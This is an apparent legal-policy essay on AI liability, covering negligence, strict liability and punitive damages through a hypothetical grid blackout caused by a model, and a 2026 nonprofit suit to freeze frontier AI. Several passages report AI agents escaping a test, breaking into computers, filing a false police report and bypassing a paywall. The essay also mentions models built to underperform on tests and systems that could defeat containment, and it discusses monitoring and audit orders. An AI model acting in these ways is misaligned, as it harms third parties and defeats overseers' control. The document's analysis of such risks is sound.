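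Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges don't hold the truck driver liable because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan does not think society accepts companies releasing systems that may do serious harm in ways they cannot predict, and thinks a developer who offered this as a defence would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had used this defence in court. Each had said it took reasonable precautions.

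Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows such a claim, but the daughter would struggle to win. Wyeth's drug was allegedly too dangerous for any patient, whereas the developer released a useful model with no known defect. She would have to show that the general risk, as it looked at release, outweighed the benefits to all the model's users. A judge might also refuse to let a jury decide that question. The Restatement (Third) of Torts recognises that courts may find no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent.

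The early suits are weak evidence of how developers will defend themselves in a case like this one. Most of them concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions. Developers had foreseen these harms and say they had tested for them, so they had no reason to plead that science could not have predicted them.

### Which careless act caused the blackout?

The daughter must also prove tortious-aspect causation, meaning that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the death. *Zuchowicz v. United States* shows why this can be difficult. A Navy hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The plaintiff had to prove that the overdose, and not just the drug, caused the disease, because giving her the drug was not careless. This was difficult because hardly anyone had taken such a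 dose before.

Weil argues that this kind of proof will be difficult because AI models are opaque. The difficulty depends on which act the daughter says was careless.

| Alleged carelessness | Proof that it was careless | Proof that it caused the death |
|---|---|---|
| Too little safety testing | Possible if other developers tested more | Fails, because no known test would have revealed the behaviour |
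| No lock on commands to industrial equipment | Strong if the lock was cheap and the danger known | Strong if the lock would have blocked the commands |
| No monitoring of the model's actions | Fairly strong | Depends on whether anyone could have reacted in time |
| Releasing the model at all | Weak, because the model was useful and had no known defect | Very strong, because without the release there is no blackout |

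Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning (the "heeding presumption"). Similarly, Judge Calabresi's approach in *Zuchowicz* lets a jury infer causation from the increased risk.

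California's Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The daughter could make a similar argument against a developer that failed to keep the logs needed to reconstruct what its model did.

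These cases help her with the missing lock or the missing monitoring, but not with the claim about testing. Judges have been lenient where the careless act raised the risk or destroyed the evidence, and skipping a test that would have found nothing does neither. Weil's concern is therefore justified for testing, but opacity doesn't prevent every claim from succeeding, because an engineer can show that a lock would have stopped the model's commands without knowing why the model sent them.

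### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

In 1863 an English court ruled for a man who was hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window as he walked past. He did not know what had gone wrong inside, but the judges reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

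The malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for AI works in a similar way. It could cover models that behave as a human wrongdoer would, as well as models that violate a clear expectation of safety. A model that shut down a power grid would do both. In the milder version, the malfunction alone would allow a jury to find the developer careless. In the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

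One reason for such a rule is that the daughter may struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside testers used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

The inference is weaker for the blackout than for the barrel, because we know roughly how barrels come to fall but not how often a carefully developed model would do what this one did. The experts also agree that no known test would have revealed the behaviour, which is good evidence for the developer. Under the milder rule, the daughter's case would reach a jury, which might then side with the developer. The stronger rule would help her more, because the developer would also have to explain why it had not installed the lock.

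Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that product liability law's existing malfunction doctrine could penalise safety measures. If a developer programs a filter to block harmful content, any harmful content that gets through departs from what the developer intended. The law could treat that as a malfunction and hold the developer liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". He would instead ask whether the filter was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

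That works better for customers than for bystanders such as the man on the ventilator, who bought nothing from the developer and never saw a warning. Ramakrishnan avoids the problem by using the expectations of society as a whole.

### Should frontier AI count as abnormally dangerous?

Weil would rather the daughter not have to prove carelessness. The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that even with every precaution, dynamite may throw debris somewhere unexpected. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to the owner of a pet tiger, who has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand, even if the cage was a good one.

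Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the second condition because so few companies can afford the computing power. He expects the dispute to be about the first, and accepts that treating AI as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend strict liability.

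Strict liability also requires a foreseeable risk, so a developer escapes liability under this rule too if it persuades the judge that nobody could have foreseen any serious danger from its model. The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case from Washington State, blasting frightened the mother mink on a fur farm into killing their young. The court held that the blasters were not strictly liable, because frightening nervous mink is not one of the risks that make people consider blasting dangerous.

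A statute could settle both points in advance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, lists crippled critical infrastructure among the harms that frontier AI could cause in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026). It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when developers hold the evidence about design and training.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for several reasons. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to those who use them. Powerful models may soon be common, and would then no longer meet the second condition. Judges would also have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous, and it isn't obvious when finding a flaw in a power company's software becomes an attack.

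The main objection is that a developer keeps only part of the benefit its model creates. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may withhold abilities that would do more good than harm, for instance by making the model refuse to discuss safe doses of a medicine. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough, because a developer with generous public funding would still save money by making the model refuse.

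This objection is much weaker in the blackout case. It concerns abilities that people want but some misuse, and nobody wants a model that shuts down the grid unasked. Ramakrishnan is open to applying strict product liability to malfunctions this egregious, though it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey doubt that a single rule can work for all of AI. They argue that courts should use negligence for some uses and harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. They also think the opacity of AI is manageable, because courts can ask, without looking inside the model, whether a company behaved reasonably or sold a defective design. Kenneth Abraham was more pessimistic in 2019, when he and Robert Rabin warned that highly automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional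 tort law. His newer view fits the blackout, where the daughter's best evidence concerns a missing lock rather than the model's reasoning.

Some critics fear that liability will spread too far. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball accepts that supporters of AI liability sincerely want developers to compete on safety, and that they have a point. But he worries that the American liability system could "subsume AI" if nobody restrains it. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has argued that differing state rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. The critics' concern is reasonable for everyday chatbot errors, where thousands of small claims could make a useful product unaffordable, but it is a poor reason to leave 400 families without compensation.

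### When the company cannot pay

Suppose the developer is worth $5 billion. After a loss of $100 billion, it can pay at most five cents on the dollar, whatever the court decides. It also has less reason to be careful beforehand, because it has only $5 billion to lose.

Suppose also that the $40 million control system would cut the chance of the blackout from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The expected loss to society would fall by 0.6 percent of $100 billion, or $600 million, so the Hand formula clearly requires the system. The table shows whether the company would gain from buying it.

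| Rule | Expected payment without the system | Expected payment with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the company could pay in full | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| Strict liability, with $5 billion in assets | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Negligence, if courts always judge care correctly | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Negligence, if juries blame a careful company half the time | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |

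Under strict liability, the company would spend $40 million to save $30 million, so it wouldn't buy the system. Under an accurate negligence rule, that same $40 million would save it $50 million, because a careful company pays nothing even if the blackout happens. Ramakrishnan makes this argument with different numbers, and adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best safety practices may save the firm.

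The last row shows that if juries blame careful companies more than half the time, the system is no longer worth buying under a negligence rule either.

The argument also depends on how courts treat causation. The system would prevent six of every ten blackouts that would happen without it. If the evidence cannot show whether this blackout was one of the six, there is a 60 percent chance that the missing system caused it, and the daughter wins. But if the system would cut the risk only from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, there would be only a 40 percent chance that its absence caused any given blackout, even though it would still save society an expected $400 million. Plaintiffs would then always lose under the ordinary standard of proof, and negligence law would give the company no reason to buy the system. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence therefore works only if judges are as flexible about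 causation as *Zuchowicz* and *Haft* suggest.

The leading developers are worth far more than $5 billion. In this example, strict liability gives a company enough reason to buy the system once it has about $6.7 billion to lose. But much of an AI company's value consists of expected future profits, which might disappear right after a blackout. Ramakrishnan also worries about the time between the disaster and the judgment. A company facing bankruptcy has little more to lose, so it might gamble on quickly building an even more powerful model.

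Insurance would reduce the problem. Weil suggests requiring developers to carry cover that grows with the dangerous abilities of their models, so that they would have to persuade an insurer before training or releasing one. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) would combine strict liability with insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private cover and share the cost of a larger accident up to a limit. Either plan encourages care only if the insurer charges less for a model with the control system than for one without it, and insurers have very little data for setting that difference.

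### Damages for near misses

No insurer could cover the worst AI disasters. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore make companies pay for those risks earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they exist. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes this as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

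Suppose the model had first cut off one town for a few hours and caused $10 million of harm. Suppose also that releasing such a model carries a 10 percent risk of an accident like that and a 1 in 100,000 risk of a related disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer take that loss into account, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million for the town, because a 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $100 million.

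Weil acknowledges that current law does not allow such punitive damages. They require malice or recklessness, and a developer that ran every known test has acted with neither. Courts have also never based punitive damages on disasters that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change these rules.

The US Constitution is a further obstacle, which ordinary legislation cannot remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. Weil's award in this example is 100 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil could cite a 1993 ruling in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.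 But that harm threatened the party that sued, while the disaster Weil has in mind threatens everybody. A legislature might avoid the problem by charging developers a fee for risk, which would be closer to regulation than to tort law.

The plan could also lead a developer to prevent the small accidents that bring lawsuits without making the large disaster any less likely. Weil would therefore allow extra damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A lock that blocks a command to a substation may pass that test if it would also stop an attack on the whole grid, but not if the larger danger came from a model that could work around it.

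Weil also concedes that his scheme would work badly if companies expect few near misses. Courts cannot announce a rule until someone brings a case, and no one can sue after human extinction. If a model causes an irreversible disaster without warning, its developer will never face a claim for damages, so a court could help only by ordering the developer to stop beforehand.

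## The 2026 suit for an injunction against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in California's Superior Court in San Francisco. They asked the court to prevent a disaster by stopping the companies from building more capable AI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the nonprofit that had sued OpenAI six weeks earlier over the Hugging Face break-in.

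### The order they want

According to Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, the groups want to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying additional AI models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a more limited request with two parts:

1. The companies may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than the most capable ones they had on the day of the complaint.
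2. They may not use AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

A company could therefore keep selling its current models and release cheaper or safer ones, provided the new ones were no more capable. The order would also limit each company to its own current level of capability. Read literally, it would let a company with a powerful unreleased model sell that model, while preventing a weaker competitor from catching up.

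Earlier plaintiffs had also tried to stop AI companies. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explains why he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show it had adequate safety measures. Another suit alleged 15 wrongs by OpenAI and Microsoft, including negligently releasing AI that was likely to cause human extinction. Roitblat criticised that complaint as speculative and "short on facts" in *Lawsuit Seeks Halt to OpenAI Artificial Intelligence*, but the 2026 plaintiffs have many more facts to cite.

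Meta declined to comment on the case and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The article found no ruling as of 13 November.

### Past incidents and future catastrophe

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July. It then lists other incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control: trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, getting into an Australian government healthcare database, sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

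The groups also allege that AI could enable attacks with biological weapons and that it will soon begin improving itself without human help, until people can no longer control or even understand it. Much of their evidence consists of statements by the companies and their executives.

Some of the most dramatic statements are weak evidence against the companies. Sam Altman was not speaking for OpenAI when he said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", because he co-founded the company months later. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, when SpaceX made only rockets and spacecraft.

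A statement Anthropic made two days before the suit is more useful. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could reply that companies list every conceivable danger in such filings to guard against investor lawsuits. But this warning is unusually specific, and securities law gives a company good reason to be accurate.

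Bot Mutiny lists five business practices that the groups call unlawful. The table shows how much of each has already happened.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Several incidents, some of which the developers have admitted |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | The July escape, which ended after people intervened |
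| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Warnings and test results, but no catastrophe |
| Letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves | The companies' statements that this is approaching |
| Developing AI that matches or surpasses people | The companies' plans and forecasts |

The legal claim rests mostly on the break-ins and the escape, the only items on the list that have already interfered with anyone's property. The groups' main difficulty is that their best evidence supports a smaller order than the halt they want. Better containment might be enough to prevent more break-ins, so they need the feared catastrophes to justify a halt.

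The newsletter writer Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, similarly finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the injunction will be considerably harder to obtain. He also objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Regulators approve drugs whose workings scientists do not fully understand, for instance, because trials show what the drugs do. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported in September that lawyers were sceptical of the suit.

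### California's Unfair Competition Law

The groups, like LASST in its suit, rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff can sue on any one of these three grounds.

A practice is **unlawful** if it violates some other law. The plaintiff can often rely on a law that she could not enforce directly. In 1998, for example, the California Supreme Court let a company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal statute behind the claim gave private parties no right to sue.

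A practice can be **unfair** even if no other law forbids it. California's courts have not agreed on a test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others require a connection to a policy that legislators have adopted.

A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive the public. Hetzscholdt describes the case as resting mainly on the other two grounds, which makes sense because the groups' best evidence is that the companies were frank about the danger.

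The statute also covers a person who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a judge can act before the practice begins. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction and the return of money that the defendant took from her, but not damages. These groups want only an injunction, so they do not have to show that the companies took money from them. They must still have lost money or property because of the practice.

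### Have the groups lost money?

Until 2004 anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening thousands of small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Voters then limited private suits to people who had "lost money or property" because of the practice they were suing over.

An organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time, as the doctors' association did in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had penalised doctors for sending patients to specialists outside its network, and the association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members. That time could count as lost money because the association paid its staff and could have given them other work.

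EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to AI risks. If it can document the hours it shifted, it has a claim much like the doctors'. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because the companies can argue that a group founded to deal with AI risk was doing its normal work. The case can continue if one of the four groups qualifies.

The companies could also argue that the hours must result from the practice the group wants to stop. Aetna's policy was in force and affected the association's members. The time Irreplaceable spent responding to real break-ins is similar, but time spent preparing for superintelligence looks more like the voluntary precautions that the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count in *Clapper*. The groups can answer that California's voters did not copy every federal limit, and that the doctors' association did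 not have to wait for a patient to be hurt. The groups should win on the break-ins, but a judge could still decide that their standing does not extend to every practice on their list.

### Which law did the companies break?

No California statute prohibits developing superintelligence. According to Bot Mutiny, the groups therefore argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Dino reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems. California's definition of a nuisance covers both kinds of harm. A public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

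A nuisance claim avoids a problem in LASST's suit, which depends on a statute against "knowingly" accessing computers, because a company can create a nuisance without knowing about each break-in. The groups can cite a 2017 ruling in which a California appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes. Those companies, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The AI companies also promote products whose dangers they have described.

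However, lead paint was already in the walls and poisoning children. A court can stop a threatened nuisance, but the mere possibility that one will develop is not enough. The companies would also argue that a few break-ins harmed particular organisations, not the public. The groups could point to reports, repeated in their complaint, that several companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. If the evidence confirms numbers like that, the nuisance claim is plausible for break-ins but would remain weak for extinction.

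A claim of unfairness does not depend on nuisance law. The companies would cite a 1999 California Supreme Court ruling that judges may not condemn a practice as unfair if another law clearly permits it. SB 53 probably does not block the claim, because it requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report some incidents but does not clearly permit them to develop any system they like. The judge would still have to weigh the harm of AI development against its usefulness, with no better figures than Posner had for the Long Island collider.

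### One case against five companies

The groups need evidence against each company. A judge cannot stop SpaceX from training models just because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Together, the incidents disclosed so far and the warnings in the complaint provide stronger evidence against some companies than others.

| Company | Known break-ins | Warning quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
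| OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | Altman wrote that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence |
| Anthropic | Real organisations reached during tests | Dario Amodei put the risk of a very bad outcome at about 25 percent |
| Google | Real companies reached during tests | A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Meta | A company reached during a test by an outside firm | Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the need to keep humanity in control |
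| SpaceX | None in the complaint's opening account | Musk said that AI could cause "civilization destruction" |

SpaceX has the best argument for being dismissed from the case. The groups can reply that the statute covers practices a company only proposes to engage in, and that SpaceX trains similar models with similar methods. This reply would be persuasive if SpaceX's models also broke out of their environments in tests.

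Against a claim about a future catastrophe, the companies can argue that stopping five developers would leave Chinese developers free to build the same systems. This argument does not defeat a claim over break-ins, because courts regularly stop one polluter while others continue. It matters more for a claim about extinction, because a halt that gave the lead to a less careful developer could increase the danger.

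### An order before trial

A trial could be years away. If the groups want the companies to stop sooner, they have to ask for a preliminary injunction. California's test for granting one is more flexible than the federal test in *Winter*. A California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer before trial. A stronger showing on one factor reduces what the plaintiff must show on the other.

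*Butt v. State of California* (1992) shows how this can work. The Richmond school district, near San Francisco, ran out of money in 1991 and planned to close its schools six weeks early. Parents sued the state, and a judge ordered it to keep the schools open. The California Supreme Court largely upheld the order, but noted that even severe harm cannot justify an injunction if the plaintiff has no possibility of winning at trial.

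Read literally, the flexible test favours people who fear extinction, since no other harm could outweigh it, but the test counts only harm expected before trial. If Amodei's 25 percent risk covered ten years and was the same each year, the risk during a two-year wait for trial would be 1 − 0.75^0.2, or 5.6 percent. The *Butt* parents knew the date the schools would close, but a judge would probably call Amodei's estimate speculative, especially as he has not shown how he reached it.

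A plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction in California must also normally provide a bond, a guarantee to compensate the defendant if a court later decides the injunction was wrong. The judge bases the amount on the defendant's estimated losses. In the week of the suit, Anthropic announced terms for a share sale worth up to $64.35 billion, EconoTimes reported. A halt that disrupted plans on that scale at five companies could require a bond that no nonprofit could afford. California itself doesn't have to post a bond, so its attorney general could seek the same order more easily.

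The groups may therefore do better to ask for something small before trial, such as monitoring during hacking tests, and leave the halt for the final judgment. The wording of that request could matter a great deal. In California, an order that requires a defendant to do something is usually suspended while the defendant appeals, but an order to refrain from something usually is not. A company could delay an order to install monitors by appealing, but it would have to obey an order not to run hacking tests without monitors unless a court suspended it.

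### Is this a decision for a judge?

California judges may decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), residents accused nursing homes of employing too few nurses. The appeals court left the matter to the state health department, because a judge would have had to work out staffing levels for many different homes.

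The AI companies can make the same argument with more force. A judge who halted frontier AI would be weighing its dangers against its benefits for medicine, the economy and national defence. Californian politicians have also considered a stricter law than the one they adopted. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state adopted the milder SB 53 a year later.

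The groups' best reply is that no California agency licenses the training of AI models, so there is no equivalent of a health department to take over, and if the judge declines to decide, nobody will. At the federal level, EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no deadlines or penalties. A vetoed bill is also not law, and enacting one safeguard does not abolish older remedies such as nuisance.

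This reply justifies hearing the case and stopping conduct that has already harmed people, but it is less convincing as a reason for a halt. A judge can decide whether an agent broke into a hospital's computers, but has no legal standard for deciding how capable AI should be allowed to become.

### Free speech and federal law

The companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects their work. In a 2003 case about a man who had posted software for copying DVDs, the California Supreme Court accepted that computer code is speech. But it held that a judge could forbid him to publish the code if it contained stolen trade secrets, because the order would not be aimed at any idea the code expressed. A ban on training more capable models would likewise not be aimed at an idea.

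The groups can also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The owners' right to sell books did not protect the premises. An order against agents that hack computers is similar, because hacking is not speech. A complete halt is more vulnerable to challenge, since it would also stop the companies from improving writing and research systems that had harmed no one. A judge would want to know why a narrower restriction was not enough.

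A federal law could override a Californian order, but the companies would have to identify one that conflicts with it. Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress has not regulated AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order alone cannot cancel them, and the White House accord is voluntary. In 2003 the Supreme Court set aside a Californian insurance law because it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. If the United States made an AI treaty with China, the companies could cite that precedent. Congress could also end the suit by passing a law that gives federal regulators sole authority over AI.

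The companies might prefer a federal court, where the rules on standing are stricter. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to move a case there, so the deadline falls in mid-December at the earliest. A dispute between citizens of different states generally has to stay in state court if any defendant is based in the state where it was filed, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California. The companies would therefore have to argue that the claims depend on federal law.

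Even if that worked, winning on standing might not help the defendants. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing", so a federal judge might well find that the groups lack it. But when a federal court lacks jurisdiction over a case that defendants have moved from a state court, it must send the case back.

### How a court would enforce it

A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so it must be able to tell what the order forbids. The term "more capable" is not clear enough, because a new model might be better at writing software and worse at biology, and a company could make an old model more capable by giving it better tools. The judge would need a set of tests, a limit on each and an expert to run them. The companies would then have a reason to build models that underperform on those tests.

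The ban on autonomous research has a similar problem. An engineer might ask an AI agent to run 50 experiments overnight, then choose the best result herself in the morning. The agent conducts the research, but a person starts and judges it. If the agent also chose the next 50 experiments, the company would probably violate the order. Much ordinary work falls between these two cases.

Judges can supervise complicated organisations when they have to. In 2006 a federal judge appointed a receiver to run medical care in California's prisons, and the receivership lasted well over a decade. That judge could measure progress by counting doctors and avoidable deaths. The table compares orders a judge could make in the AI case.

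| Order | Facts that support it | How a judge could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor every hacking test and keep it off the internet | The July escape and similar break-ins | Inspect logs and network settings |
| Let independent auditors examine powerful models before the company uses or sells them | Developers' failures to notice what their models were doing | Read the auditors' reports |
| Stop AI from directing its own development | Companies' warnings about self-improvement | Review who approved each experiment, with many borderline cases |
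| Stop building more capable systems | Warnings and forecasts of catastrophe | Compare test scores that the companies could manipulate |

OpenAI already does much of what the containment order would require. It paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed in October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI could argue that these changes make an order unnecessary. The groups could reply that the changes show the order is practical, and that without an order OpenAI could drop the safeguards whenever it wants.

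An order for containment would not satisfy people who fear extinction, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat the containment. Audits could help if the auditors had the power to delay a model. Florida's suit against OpenAI shows what such an order might look like. The state sued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to forbid the company to develop new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reported in November that the request was still pending. Florida has one advantage over the nonprofits as a plaintiff, because its Attorney General has statutory authority to enforce consumer law in the public interest without showing that the state lost money.

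The five companies could also settle with the nonprofits, but a joint promise to slow down would carry antitrust risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes an antitrust suit accusing four of them of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Separate settlements in which each company accepted its own audits would be legally safer than a shared limit on how capable their models may become.
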